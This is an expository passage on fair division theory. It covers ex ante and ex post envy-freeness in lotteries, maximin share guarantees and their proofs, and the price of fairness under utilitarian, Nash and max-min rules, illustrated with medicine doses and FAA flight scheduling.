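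The tests can even give perverse results when some people need more than one unit. In the earlier example, Ann needs both doses of medicine to survive, while each dose would shorten Ben's illness by a day. If Ann gets both, Ben would envy her even if she had only one, so the allocation is neither EF1 nor EFX. If Ben gets both, Ann dies, yet the allocation is both EF1 and EFX, because a single dose is worthless to her and removing either one ends her envy.

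### Lotteries

A planner who cannot split a good can split the chance of getting it by holding a lottery. *Fair Division Under Boolean Valuations* (2026) calls a lottery envy-free ex ante, or before the draw, if everyone's expected value for their own share is at least their expected value for anyone else's. A lottery has a property ex post, or after the draw, if every allocation it can produce has that property.

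A lottery can be envy-free before the draw and still lead to an outcome that is not EF1. Suppose Ann gets the house with probability 5/6 and Ben gets it otherwise, while Ben always gets the car. Ann's expected utility is 6.67 and Ben's is 5, as in the equal-income market, and neither envies the other before the draw. But with probability 1/6 Ben gets both goods and Ann gets nothing. That outcome is not EF1, because Ann would envy Ben even if the house were removed from his share.

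To guarantee EF1 after the draw, the planner has to give Ann and Ben one good each. Only a fair coin toss between the two possible allocations is envy-free before the draw, because at any other odds the person less likely to get the house envies the other. The coin toss gives each of them an expected utility of 5, so the guarantee lowers Ann's expected utility by 1.67 without raising Ben's. The same method works for any two people with additive values. Hosseini and colleagues sort the goods into two bundles that satisfy EF1 whichever person gets which, and then toss a coin to assign them.

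When each person gets at most one dose, every outcome is envy-free up to one good (EF1), so only envy before the draw matters. If everyone wants a dose, avoiding that envy requires giving everyone the same chance. With 100 doses and 1,000 patients, each patient must have a 10 percent chance, however much they would benefit. If a single dose would raise Ann's chance of survival by 50 percentage points and Ben's by 10, a coin toss would save 0.3 lives on average, while giving the dose to Ann would save 0.5.

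A planner could answer that Ann has a stronger claim and give her a better chance in a lottery. *Almost Envy-Freeness for Additive Mixed Manna with Entitlements* (2026) proves that, with additive values, some lottery is always envy-free before the draw when comparisons are adjusted for the strength of each person's claim, and that it meets a weaker standard related to EF1 afterwards. But the theory takes the strength of each claim as given, so the planner still has to decide how much stronger Ann's is.

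Equal chances also don't determine how the planner draws. If the 1,000 patients are in ten wards of 100, she can draw 100 names, or draw one ward and treat everyone in it. Each patient has a 10 percent chance either way, and nobody envies anybody before the draw, but drawing a ward leaves the other nine with no doses.

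## What is a maximin share, and how much of it can everyone get?

A maximin share is a benchmark that each person can work out from her own values and the number of people, whereas checking for envy requires comparing her goods with what others received. Budish defined the maximin share in *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem* (2008, published version 2011) with a game of cut-and-choose. One person sorts all the goods into as many bundles as there are people. Everyone else picks a bundle before her, and she assumes that they will leave her the one she likes least. Her maximin share is what that last bundle is worth to her when she has sorted the goods as well as she can. If *v* is her valuation and there are *n* people, the share is the largest possible value of min(*v*(*B*₁), …, *v*(*B*ₙ)) over all ways of sorting the goods into bundles *B*₁ to *B*ₙ.

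Nobody actually plays the game. An allocation meets the standard if everyone gets a bundle worth at least their own maximin share to them.

Suppose Ann values four goods at 7, 5, 4 and 2. She can pair the first with the last and the second with the third, making two bundles worth 9 each, so her maximin share is 9. Ben values the same goods at 10, 3, 3 and 2. His values also total 18, but his most even split puts the first good in one bundle and the other three, worth 8 together, in the other. His maximin share is therefore 8, below the 9 that proportionality would require. A maximin share can't exceed the proportional amount, because the worst of *n* bundles can't be worth more than their average. If Ann gets the second and third goods and Ben gets the first and fourth, she has 9 and he has 12, so both get at least their maximin shares.

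The standard is lenient when goods are very unequal. Ann values the house at 8 and the car at 2, and Ben values them at 6 and 4, so Ann's share is 2 and Ben's is 4. Any allocation that gives each of them one good passes, although whoever gets the car envies the other. Budish acknowledges this pessimism with the example of a diamond and a rock, where even the person who gets the rock has received her share. But the standard does rule out some allocations. In another of his examples, two people divide two diamonds and two rocks, and each can take only two objects. One of them values the objects at 70, 25, 3 and 2, so her share is 28, the value of the small diamond and the prettier rock. If the other person chooses first and takes both diamonds, she gets the two rocks, which are worth only 5 to her.

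One argument for this benchmark is that a person could not expect more if everyone had her tastes. Any division would leave somebody with a bundle worth no more than her share, and dividing the goods by her own best sorting would give everyone at least that much. Giving everyone their share is harder when tastes differ, because one person's best sorting may be useless to another.

### Where the full share is out of reach

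Two people with additive values can always both get their maximin shares. Ann divides the goods into two bundles, making the one she values less as valuable to her as possible. Ben takes the bundle he prefers, and Ann gets the other. Ann gets at least her share by definition. Ben gets at least half of the total value as he judges it, and his share can't be more than half.

In *Fair Enough*, Kurokawa, Procaccia and Wang (2018) proved that with three or more people, it is not always possible to give everyone their maximin share. The result surprised them because several groups, including theirs, had run extensive automated searches without finding a counterexample. Their counterexamples depend on very precise values.

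Ezra and Garbuz (2026), in *Improved Impossibility Bounds for Maximin Share Allocations*, give an example in which four people divide eleven goods and cannot all get their maximin shares. They used ChatGPT to help search for it. Eleven is the smallest number of goods for which this can happen with four people.

| Good | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
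| Ann and Ben | 1 | 17 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 18 |
| Cara and Dana | 1 | 14 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 19 |

Everybody values the whole stock at 84 and has a maximin share of 21. Ann and Ben can each make four bundles worth 21 from goods 1–3, 4–6, 7–9 and 10–11. Cara and Dana can do it with goods 4, 7 and 10; goods 1, 5 and 11; goods 2 and 8; and goods 3, 6 and 9. Ezra and Garbuz checked all 4,194,304 allocations by computer, and in every one somebody gets 20 or less. For example, if Ann takes goods 4–6 and Ben takes goods 7–9, Cara and Dana value what remains at 1, 14, 5, 5 and 19. That adds up to 44, which is more than two shares, but the most even split is 24 and 20.

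If values are not additive, it can be impossible to give even two people their full shares, and the shortfall can be much larger. *On MMS allocations with few items* (Feige 2026) describes four goods in a two-by-two grid. Ann values a bundle at 2 if it contains a whole row, and Ben values a bundle at 2 if it contains a whole column. Each values any other nonempty bundle at 1. Both have a maximin share of 2. If Ann gets a whole row, Ben gets at most the other row, which doesn't contain a whole column, so in every allocation at least one of them gets at most half of their share. The rest of this section assumes additive values unless stated otherwise.

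### A proof that everyone can get half

A planner can always give everyone at least half of their maximin share. Amanatidis and colleagues present a proof that uses a technique called bag-filling. The proof is easiest to follow if we first scale each person's numbers so that her share is 1. This doesn't affect the result because the standard doesn't involve comparing one person's numbers with another's.

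1. If anybody values a single good at 1/2 or more, the planner gives it to them and they leave. She repeats this until no such good remains.
2. The planner puts goods into an empty bag, one at a time, until somebody values the bag at 1/2 or more. That person takes the bag and leaves, and the planner starts a new one. The last person takes everything that is left.

The first step doesn't hurt the people who stay. Before it, Cara could sort the goods into *n* bundles worth at least 1 each. After one person leaves with one good, she can move the rest of that good's bundle into the other bundles. She still has *n* − 1 bundles worth at least 1 each, for *n* − 1 people.

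When the second step begins with *k* people, each of them therefore values the remaining goods at *k* or more. To anyone who hasn't yet claimed a bag, each bag already taken was worth less than 1/2 before its last good went in, and that good was worth less than 1/2, so the whole bag was worth less than 1. After *j* bags have gone, the remaining goods are worth more than *k* − *j* to that person, which is enough to fill another bag.

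The same reasoning guarantees people more of their share when every good is small relative to it, because the difficulty comes from large goods. According to *An Improved Approximation Algorithm for Maximin Shares* (2019), Ghodsi and colleagues showed that if nobody values any good at more than a fraction α of their share, everyone can get 1 − α of it. For example, if each good is worth at most a twentieth of anyone's share, a planner can guarantee everyone 95 percent of their share.

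### From a half to seven ninths

Later proofs handle the large goods more carefully. They begin by having the planner treat everyone as if they ranked the goods in the same order. She lists each person's values from highest to lowest and treats the first as that person's value for an imaginary best good, the second as the value for an imaginary second-best good, and so on. After she divides the imaginary goods, the holder of each one picks a real good, starting with the holder of the best one. Whoever holds the fifth imaginary good picks after only four real goods are gone, so at least one of their five favorites is still available.

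When everyone ranks the goods in the same order, the planner can safely hand out certain pairs as well as single goods. Suppose *k* people remain. Any division into *k* bundles puts at least two of the best *k* + 1 goods in the same bundle. If one person leaves with the goods ranked *k* and *k* + 1, each of the others can take their own division, remove a bundle that holds two of the best *k* + 1 goods, and use those two to replace any goods now missing from the other bundles. The replacements are at least as good, so nobody's maximin share falls.

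This is enough to raise the guarantee to two thirds. The planner first gives single goods, and pairs ranked *k* and *k* + 1, to anybody who values them at 2/3 or more. When nobody does, every good after the best *k* is worth less than 1/3 to everyone who remains. She then puts one of the best *k* goods in each of *k* bags and adds the other goods to one bag at a time, giving each bag away once someone values it at 2/3 or more. Before its last good goes in, a bag is worth less than 2/3 to everyone who remains, and that good adds less than 1/3, so the bag is again worth less than 1 to everyone still waiting. Each unfilled bag holds one good worth less than 2/3, so the loose goods can't run out before everyone has a bag.

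Kurokawa and colleagues had already proved a guarantee slightly above 2/3 for any number of people, by a different method. Ghodsi and colleagues reached 3/4 in 2017, and by 2024 the record had risen only to 3/4 + 3/3836. In October 2025, Heidari, Kaviani and colleagues raised it to 10/13, about 0.769, in *Improved Maximin Share Guarantee for Additive Valuations*. Huang and Zhou (2025) then reached 7/9, about 0.778, in *A Strongly Polynomial-Time 7/9-Approximation Algorithm for Maximin Share Allocations*, and checked their main results in the proof checker Lean.

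One difficulty is that once the planner has used up the safe bundles, handing out another can lower the shares of the people who remain. In their proof, Huang and Zhou track an imaginary division of the remaining goods into bundles for each person still waiting. They let some of these bundles fall below a full share, and show that exchanges between bundles limit the loss enough for her to receive 7/9 of her maximin share.

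Huang and Zhou also had to avoid calculating the shares, because finding a person's maximin share is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every large case. Even with two people, it involves splitting a list of numbers as evenly as possible. Their procedure starts by setting each person's target at her proportional amount, which is never below her maximin share. If a run leaves somebody without a bundle, her target must have been higher than her true share, so the procedure lowers it and starts again. The target never falls below the true share, and the number of runs stays manageable.

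For small groups the known limits are closer together. Feige and Grinberg (2026), in *Approximate MMS allocations for large number of agents*, collect them.

| Number of people | Fraction a planner can always guarantee | Fraction nobody can exceed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 11/12 (0.917) | 39/40 (0.975) |
| 4 | 4/5 (0.8) | 20/21 (0.952) |
| Any number | 7/9 (0.778) | 20/21 (0.952) |

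The worst cases are probably rare. Kurokawa and colleagues mention earlier simulations with many kinds of random values, in which an allocation giving everyone a full share existed every time. Full shares are also always possible when there are only slightly more goods than people. Feige proves this for large groups of *n* people with up to about *n* + log *n* goods, even when values are not additive, as long as an extra good never makes a bundle worse. Ezra and Garbuz show that the limit is of this order by giving additive counterexamples with *n* plus some multiple of log *n* goods.

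Budish weakened the standard in another way, by letting each person sort the goods into bundles as if there were one more claimant. He proved that a market with nearly equal incomes meets this standard if the planner can add a few units of some goods. Without extra units, nobody knows whether one additional bundle is enough for every group. Feige and Grinberg proved that on the order of (log *n*)² additional bundles are enough.

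### Why large groups are easier

Two papers from November 2026 prove that the guaranteed fraction of the maximin share approaches 1 as the number of people grows. One is by Feige and Grinberg, and the other, *(1 − ε)-MMS Allocations*, is by Lin, Liu and colleagues. The two groups discovered on November 23 that they had the same result, and agreed to post their papers the next day without first exchanging proofs.

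Feige and Grinberg's main idea is to start with a sorting that suits many people and convert parts of it for everyone else. Suppose a relief agency has 50 coats, 100 blankets and 50 lamps for 100 people. Ann values a coat at 3, a blanket at 2 and a lamp at 1. Ben values a coat at 3, a blanket at 1 and a lamp at 3. Each has a maximin share of 4. Ann's best sorting has 50 bundles with a coat and a lamp and 50 with two blankets. Ben's has 50 with a coat and a blanket and 50 with a blanket and a lamp.

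Now suppose 61 people have Ann's tastes and 39 have Ben's. The agency begins with Ann's sorting. It rearranges one coat-and-lamp bundle and one two-blanket bundle into a coat with a blanket and a blanket with a lamp, which satisfies two people like Ben. Nineteen such swaps satisfy 38 of them. The last person like Ben takes a coat and a lamp, which are worth 6 to him. This leaves 61 bundles from Ann's sorting, one for each person who shares her tastes.

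Feige and Grinberg call a set of bundles that can be rearranged in this way a block. They prove that if there are a limited number of types of good, and no bundle contains too many goods, the blocks needn't be larger than a certain size, however many people there are. In a large group, therefore, the swaps leave only a few people unserved. There are many unconverted bundles, and on average they are worth at least a full share to these people, so enough of the bundles must be acceptable. Small groups don't have enough bundles for this. In the example with eleven goods, the only block is the whole stock, so a swap could only convert all four bundles to suit Cara and Dana, or none of them.

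Much of the proof is about treating real goods as if they came in only a few types. Rounding everyone's values for the large goods down to a short list of numbers takes away a small part of each person's share, which is one reason the theorem guarantees nearly all of a share rather than all of it. Feige and Grinberg then divide the ranked goods into a limited number of intervals and treat the goods within an interval as almost interchangeable.

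Lin and colleagues let each person spread their claim over many candidate bundles, each worth nearly a full share to them. If a planner can satisfy these fractional claims with some goods left over at every level of value, the planner can round the claims to whole bundles and use the spare goods to serve the last few people. If the planner can't satisfy the claims this way, almost everyone agrees about which goods hold nearly all the value, and this agreement makes another construction possible.

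Neither proof helps much with groups of realistic size. Lin and colleagues show that the unavoidable shortfall is at most of order (log log *n* / log *n*)^(1/8). Ignoring the constant factor, which they don't state, their bound guarantees more than Huang and Zhou's 7/9 only when the number of people has more than a million digits. Ezra and Garbuz prove that the shortfall can be more than 1/(400,000 (log *n*)²), with logarithms to base 2, which is roughly one part in 160 million for a million people. So 7/9 remains the best proven guarantee for a town or a hospital, but no known result rules out a fraction extremely close to 1.

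### Shares, envy and the worst-off

The maximin share is related to max-min fairness. Budish describes the share as a Rawlsian guarantee from behind a "thin veil of ignorance", a phrase he takes from the economist Hervé Moulin. Each person knows her own tastes and what there is to divide, but not what others want, and she makes her worst outcome as good as possible. Unlike max-min fairness, this sets a separate minimum for each person, so a planner needn't decide whether Ann is worse off than Ben.

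| Standard | What the planner needs to know | Can she always meet it with indivisible goods? |
|---|---|---|
| Envy-freeness | How each person ranks the bundles that people receive | No |
| Full maximin share | The number of people, and how each person ranks all possible bundles | With additive values, only for two people |
| Max-min fairness | Everyone's utility on a common scale | Yes |

A procedure can work with little information about people's rankings. In Lin and colleagues' procedure for large groups, people only say which of two bundles they prefer and never give numerical values.

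With additive values, an envy-free allocation gives everyone their maximin share. If Ann likes no bundle better than her own, hers is worth at least the average to her, and her maximin share is at most that average. An allocation can give everyone their maximin share without being envy-free, as the house and the car show.

Max-min fairness and the maximin share don't imply each other. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing four identical books, which Ann values at 10 each and Ben at 1 each. Max-min fairness gives Ben three books, because that raises the lowest utility to 3. Ann then gets only one book, although her maximin share is two. Conversely, in the example of the house and the car, giving Ann the car respects both maximin shares but lowers the smallest utility from 4 to 2.

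Envy-freeness up to one good (EF1) doesn't guarantee even half of a person's maximin share. Suppose three people all value two goods at 3 each and three goods at 1 each. Everyone's maximin share is 3, because the goods can be split into three bundles worth 3 each, with the three small goods together in one bundle. If two people each get a large good and a small one, and the third gets only a small one, the allocation is EF1, but the third person has only a third of her share.

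Envy-freeness implies proportionality, which implies the maximin share, so a planner can try for the strongest of the three first and fall back to the next if it can't be met. Kurokawa and colleagues describe how the website Spliddit did this. It looked for an envy-free allocation, then, if none existed, for a proportional one, and failing that for the largest fraction of the maximin share it could give everyone. Among the allocations that met the standard it reached, it chose the one with the highest total value. In 2016 Spliddit switched to the Nash rule. In theory that rule guarantees only a fraction of the share of order 1/√*n*, but Kurokawa and colleagues report that it does much better in practice.

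### When there are fewer units than people

With 100 doses for 1,000 patients, everyone's maximin share is zero, because any way of sorting the doses into 1,000 bundles leaves at least 900 empty. The planner could give all 100 doses to one person and everyone would still get at least their maximin share.

Losing one dose can reduce the maximin guarantee to nothing. With 1,000 doses for 1,000 patients who each need one, each patient's share is a full dose, and the only allocation that meets the guarantee gives everyone one. With 999 doses, everyone's share is zero. Approximations don't help, since 7/9 of zero is zero. Budish's version, which calculates the share as if there were one extra claimant, is zero even with 1,000 doses.

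Budish points out that when each person receives one object, even a "dictatorship", in which people take turns choosing in a fixed order, gives everyone at least their maximin share. He thinks this helps explain why such rules seem acceptable for assigning school places or housing. The result is less reassuring for a scarce treatment, because the maximin share standard doesn't restrict who chooses first.

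A planner can make the guarantee meaningful by changing what she divides or who the claimants are. If she divides chances of a dose, which are divisible, each patient's share is a 10 percent chance, the same as an envy-free lottery would require. If she instead treats ten hospital wards as the claimants, 100 doses can be split into ten lots of ten, so each ward is entitled to what ten doses are worth to it. But then a ward with 20 patients has the same claim as a ward with 200, and each ward still has to decide which of its patients to treat.

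## How much total benefit does fairness cost?

When bad weather closes runways, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must decide which airlines' flights to delay. Researchers have designed schedules that would minimise the total cost of the delays, but Bertsimas and colleagues observed in 2011 that the FAA had not adopted most of them, apparently because some airlines would lose out. They therefore asked how much total benefit a planner gives up by insisting on a fair division.

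The planner considers every possible division and the utilities it would produce, such as (8, 4) if A goes to Ann and B to Ben. These combinations form the utility set. The price of fairness is the fraction of the largest total utility that a fair rule loses. For Ann and Ben, it is 2.8 percent under the Nash rule and 4.8 percent under max-min fairness.

Bertsimas and colleagues assume that the utility set is convex, meaning that if two combinations of utilities are possible, so is any mixture of them. This holds when people can split the goods and an extra unit never adds more utility than the one before. It also holds if the planner can use lotteries and counts expected utilities.

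Without convexity, max-min can lose almost all of the total benefit even when there are only two people. Suppose there are two doses of a medicine, Ann and Ben each need both doses to survive, and a single dose only eases the symptoms. A max-min planner who can't hold a lottery gives them one dose each, and both die. If she can toss a coin for the pair of doses, each has an even chance of surviving, and the expected total benefit is as high as possible.

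### The largest possible loss

Suppose each of *n* people would reach the same maximum utility if the planner served only that person. Bertsimas and colleagues proved that max-min fairness then loses at most a fraction 1 − 4*n*/(*n* + 1)² of the largest possible total utility, and the Nash rule loses at most 1 − (2√*n* − 1)/*n*.

| People | Max-min, worst case | Nash, 2011 bound | Nash, exact worst case |
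|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% | 8.6% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 36.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 44.4% | 30.6% | 30.0% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 46.8% | 46.7% |
| 100 | 96.1% | 81.0% | 81.0% |

The last column comes from Cao, Ding and Granot's *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2023). The max-min formula is exact for any number of people, but the Nash formula is exact only when *n* is a perfect square. For other numbers, it is inexact because the 2011 proof allows one borderline person to need few resources in one part of the calculation and many in another. The difference matters most for two people, where the Nash rule can reduce total benefit by at most 6.7 percent.

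The proof for max-min fairness starts by scaling the utilities so that everyone's maximum is 1. Let φ be the highest utility that everyone can reach at the same time.

1. Max-min fairness gives everyone at least φ, so the total is at least *n*φ.
2. The planner can't raise everyone above φ. Because the utility set is convex, it follows that there are weights, one for each person and adding up to 1, such that the weighted sum of utilities never exceeds φ.
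3. If the planner serves one person alone, that person's utility is 1 and the weighted sum equals their weight. So no weight exceeds φ.
4. If everyone had a utility of 1, the weighted sum would be 1, which is too high. Giving up a unit of utility lowers the sum by at most φ, so the planner must give up at least (1 − φ)/φ units. The largest total is therefore at most *n* − (1 − φ)/φ.

Max-min fairness thus keeps at least *n*φ/(*n* + 1 − 1/φ) of the largest possible total benefit. This fraction is smallest when φ = 2/(*n* + 1), where it equals 4*n*/(*n* + 1)².

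The loss reaches this limit in a simple communication network. Three links in a row can each carry one unit of traffic. Each link has a local user who needs only that link, and two long-distance users each need all three links at once. The utilitarian planner gives every local user a full link, for a total of 3, and the long-distance users get nothing. Under max-min fairness, each link carries one local user and two long-distance users, so all five get 1/3. The total is 1.67, a loss of 44.4 percent, which is the worst case for five users. Under the Nash rule, each local user gets 0.6 and each long-distance user gets 0.2, a loss of 26.7 percent.

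Fairness reduces the total benefit here because one unit for a long-distance user takes up capacity that could provide three units to local users. The same arithmetic applies to three doses of a medicine if three patients need one dose each for the full benefit, two others each need all three, and part of a course gives part of the benefit.

With two people, a large loss under one rule doesn't imply a loss under the other. Suppose Ann values A at 10 and B at nothing, while Ben values each at 5. The total is highest, at 15, when Ann gets A and Ben gets B, which is also the Nash division. Max-min fairness moves a third of A to Ben, leaving each with 6.67. The total falls by 11.1 percent, the largest loss possible with two people.

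### Rules between the extremes

The utilitarian, Nash and max-min rules are members of the family with the parameter α, at α = 0, at α = 1 and in the limit of large α. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, extended the bound to the whole family. When everyone has the same maximum utility, the loss is at most

1 − min [*x*^(1 + 1/α) + *n* − *x*] / [*x*^(1 + 1/α) + (*n* − *x*)*x*],

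where the minimum is over all *x* from 1 to *n*.

The network example explains this formula. Suppose there are *x* links, each with its own local user, and the other *n* − *x* people are long-distance users. The rule with parameter α gives each local user *x*^(1/α) times as much as a long-distance user, and the fraction in the formula is the part of the largest total that remains. The formula uses the value of *x* that makes this fraction smallest. It allows *x* to be a fraction, so the bound can be slightly too high. In large groups, this minimum shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−α/(α + 1)), which is 1/√*n* for the Nash rule and 1/*n* for max-min fairness.

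Bertsimas and colleagues also calculate a "price of efficiency", which is how far the lowest utility can fall below its level under max-min fairness. For four people, their formulas give the following limits.

| α | Largest loss of total utility | Largest loss of the lowest utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 83% |
| 1 (Nash) | 25% | 56% |
| 2 | 30% | 32% |
| 3 | 32% | 21% |
| Max-min | 36% | 0% |

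A planner can use these figures to choose α. If she will accept a loss of up to 20 percent of the total, she can set α as high as about 0.6. If she will instead accept a 20 percent drop in the lowest utility, she needs an α of about 3. An α of 2 makes the limits on the two losses about equal. Bertsimas and colleagues add that with four parties there is little point in going above 2 without going all the way to max-min fairness, because the total has little further to fall.

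They recommend choosing α from worst cases because airlines would argue over which days of past data to include, since each day favors different airlines. But the two columns come from different worst cases. The total falls most when several people need a lot of the resource to benefit, and the lowest utility falls most when only one person does. No single problem produces both worst-case losses, so making the limits equal doesn't make the actual losses equal.

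### When some people can gain more than others

The bounds above depend on everyone having the same maximum. Cao and colleagues accept this assumption when the numbers only represent each person's preferences, since the planner can then rescale them. They reject it when the numbers measure a quantity such as years of life, minutes of delay or money.

In the earlier example, a single dose would raise Ann's chance of survival by 50 percentage points and Ben's by 10. The Nash rule gives each of them a 50 percent chance of getting the dose. So does the version of max-min fairness that Bertsimas and colleagues use, which gives everyone the same fraction of the most they could gain. This lottery saves 0.3 lives on average, 40 percent fewer than the 0.5 saved by giving the dose to Ann.

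The less Ben could gain, the closer the loss comes to 50 percent. Cao and colleagues prove that for *n* people the worst-case loss under both rules is 1 − 1/*n*. The loss approaches this limit when one person can gain far more than everyone else, because each person gets about 1/*n* of their own maximum and only that person's maximum has much effect on the total. For ten people, allowing maximum gains to differ raises the worst case to 90 percent, from 46.7 percent under the Nash rule and 66.9 percent under max-min fairness.

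Max-min fairness without rescaling can reduce the total benefit even more. To equalise the expected gains, the planner must give Ann the dose with probability only 1/6. The lottery then saves 0.17 lives on average, a loss of 67 percent, and the loss approaches 100 percent as Ben's possible gain shrinks toward zero.

### The price of avoiding envy

In *The efficiency of fair division*, Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues studied how much total benefit is lost by requiring envy-freeness when people have additive values and all assign the same value to the whole stock. Their measure is the ratio of the largest possible total benefit to the largest total under an envy-free division. For two people and divisible goods, the ratio is 8 − 4√3 in the worst case, or about 1.072, which is a loss of 6.7 percent.

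The total benefit lost to fairness grows with the number of people. Suppose nine people divide three goods, and each person values all three together at 9. Three specialists each want a different good and value it at 9. The other six are generalists, who value each good at 3. The largest possible total benefit is 27, when each specialist gets the good she wants.

In an envy-free division, everyone must get a share they value at 1 or more, a ninth of what they think the whole is worth. A generalist needs a third of a good for that, so the six generalists need the equivalent of two goods. That leaves the specialists the equivalent of one good, worth 9 to them. The total is therefore at most 9 + 6 = 15, a loss of 44.4 percent.

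This is also the worst case for the Nash rule with nine people. When goods are divisible and values are additive, the Nash division is the one a market would produce if everyone had the same income, so nobody envies anybody. The best envy-free division therefore has at least as high a total as the Nash division, so the Nash bound also limits the price of envy-freeness. The example extends to any square number of people and always reaches the bound.

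Caragiannis and colleagues did not have this argument and could prove only that the loss for nine people is at most 88 percent. In *Optimal Bounds on the Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (2020), Barman, Bhaskar and Shah credit Bertsimas and colleagues with settling the worst case, in which the largest total is of order √*n* times the best envy-free total.

Equitability, which requires everyone to have the same utility, can reduce total benefit more. For two people, the largest total can be 9/8 of the best equitable total, a loss of 11.1 percent. With *n* people, the ratio grows in proportion to *n* instead of √*n*.

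### Indivisible goods

Some sets of indivisible goods have no envy-free division, and Caragiannis and colleagues leave these cases out of their calculation. Bei, Lu and colleagues point out in *The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (2019) that this makes comparisons between standards unreliable. With additive values, every envy-free division is proportional, so where an envy-free division exists, requiring one loses at least as much total benefit as requiring proportionality. Envy-freeness can still appear to lose less overall, because some of the cases in which proportionality loses the most have no envy-free division and aren't counted.

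Envy-freeness up to one good (EF1) avoids this problem because an EF1 division always exists. Barman and colleagues proved that when everyone assigns the same total value to the whole stock, requiring EF1 reduces the maximum total benefit by a factor that is also of order √*n* in the worst case. Without that condition, the factor is of order *n*.

For two people, the largest total can be up to 8/7 of the best EF1 total, so requiring EF1 can lower the total by up to 12.5 percent. An example in the survey by Amanatidis and colleagues shows how. Suppose Ann values three goods at 32, 34 and 34, and Ben values them at 0, 50 and 50. The total is largest, at 132, when Ann gets the first good and Ben gets the other two. But Ann would still envy Ben if one of his goods were removed, because she values the remaining one at 34 and her own at 32. EF1 therefore requires giving her one of his goods as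 well, which lowers the total to 116, a loss of 12.1 percent. As the first good's value to Ann gets closer to that of the others, the loss approaches 12.5 percent. *A Complete Landscape for the Price of Envy-Freeness* (2024) proves that it can't be higher.

If Ann and Ben can value the whole stock differently, the ratio of the highest possible total benefit to the highest total under EF1 can approach 2. For example, if Ann values each of two goods at 100 and Ben values each at 1, EF1 requires giving them one each, so the total is 101 instead of 200.

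If people can use only three different numbers to value goods, the loss of total benefit shrinks only in small groups. *The Price of EF1 for Few Agents with Additive Ternary Valuations* (2025) shows that the worst-case ratio for two people falls from 8/7 to 12/11. For three people it is between 1.2 and 1.256, but for large groups it still grows at least in proportion to √*n*.

Fairness can reduce total benefit much more when some items are burdens. For unwanted tasks, the price of EF1 is 5/4 for two people and has no limit for three or more. *Weighted Fair Division of Indivisible Mixed Manna* (2026) shows that when people divide a mixture of goods and burdens, the price has no limit even for two people who agree about which items are burdens and value the whole collection equally. In one of its examples, the largest possible total benefit is 5, but the largest under EF1 is 1.67.

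All these figures assume that the planner finds the EF1 division with the highest total. Bei and colleagues also define a "strong" price of fairness, based on the EF1 division with the lowest total. The two prices can differ greatly, because some procedures, such as the envy-cycle procedure, may produce an EF1 division with a low total.

For scarce treatments, however, EF1 does not reduce total benefit when each patient can use at most one dose, because every allocation then satisfies it, including the one with the largest total.

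### Typical losses

A planner can learn little from worst cases about what to expect. If Ann and Ben each have a utility equal to the square root of the total amount they receive, an equal split gives the highest total utility. It is also the Nash and the max-min division, so fairness does not reduce total utility in this case.

Large groups can also come close to this, although their worst cases are the most severe. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* assumes that each person's value for each good is an independent random draw from the same distribution. If the distribution rarely produces extreme values, the loss under max-min fairness tends to zero as the numbers of people and goods grow together.

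Suppose 1,000 people divide 1,000 goods, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each person has on average about seven goods worth more than 0.993 to them. That is roughly enough for everyone to get one, so the maximin rule gives the worst-off person about 0.993. Since no division can give an average of more than 1 per person, the maximin rule loses less than about 1 percent of the greatest possible total benefit.

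The result depends on the draws being independent, because then nobody needs an unusually large amount of every good to benefit. A hospital may have patients who need three times as much of everything as others for the same benefit, and treating more patients doesn't remove this difference.

Bertsimas and colleagues (2012) tested the rules on real data. Using a detailed model of US airspace, they rescheduled about 4,000 flights by four airlines on two days of severe weather. They measured each airline's utility as the minutes of delay it saved compared with the FAA's usual practice of prioritizing flights in the order of the original schedule.

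On May 13, 2005, the utilitarian schedule would have saved 4,230 minutes, about 9 percent of all delay, but one airline would have saved 2,250 minutes and another nothing. A max-min fair schedule would have saved 3,870 minutes, or 967.5 for each airline. That is 8.5 percent less than the utilitarian total, while the worst possible loss for four parties is 36 percent. On July 27, 2006, the loss would have been 5.6 percent. These are only two days, but the fair schedule would have kept most of the savings on both.

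### A price compared with what?

Bertsimas and colleagues give two reasons for measuring the loss against the largest sum of utilities. Many organisations try to maximise such a sum, for example the traffic on a network or the years of life patients gain from transplants. And when people can pay each other, a larger total can make everyone better off. If Ann's and Ben's utilities were in dollars, Ann could take all of A and pay Ben $2, and both would have $6 instead of the $5.71 they get under max-min fairness.

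The argument from compensation is strong when people can pay each other, but Bertsimas and colleagues study cases in which they can't. Moving from the max-min division to the utilitarian one gives Ann 2.29 more and takes 1.71 from Ben. The total rises, but if Ann can't pay Ben, nothing makes up for his loss. In such cases, the sum measures efficiency only because we define efficiency that way.

They consider some loss unavoidable if a division is to be ethically acceptable and people are to adopt it, and they don't argue that planners should choose the utilitarian division. They say, reasonably, that knowing the size of the loss helps planners judge which fair rule to use. But if the airlines would block the utilitarian schedule, its extra savings were never available. Compared with the FAA's actual practice, the max-min schedule would have saved 3,870 minutes on that day in 2005.

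The word "price" also suggests that the utilitarian division is the natural starting point and that fairness departs from it. Returning stolen goods lowers total benefit if the thief enjoyed them more than the owner does, but few people would call that loss the price of returning them. Someone who thinks Ben is entitled to part of A could likewise object to calling the 0.57 lost under max-min fairness a price.

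*Egalitarian Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (2024) instead measures losses against the highest attainable minimum utility. For Ann and Ben, the utilitarian division lowers the minimum from 5.71 to 4, a loss of 30 percent, and the Nash division lowers it by 12.5 percent.

The percentage of total benefit lost also depends on the scale of each person's numbers. Tripling Ann's numbers leaves the Nash division unchanged, but raises its total to 25 and the largest possible total to 30, so the loss rises from 2.8 to 16.7 percent.

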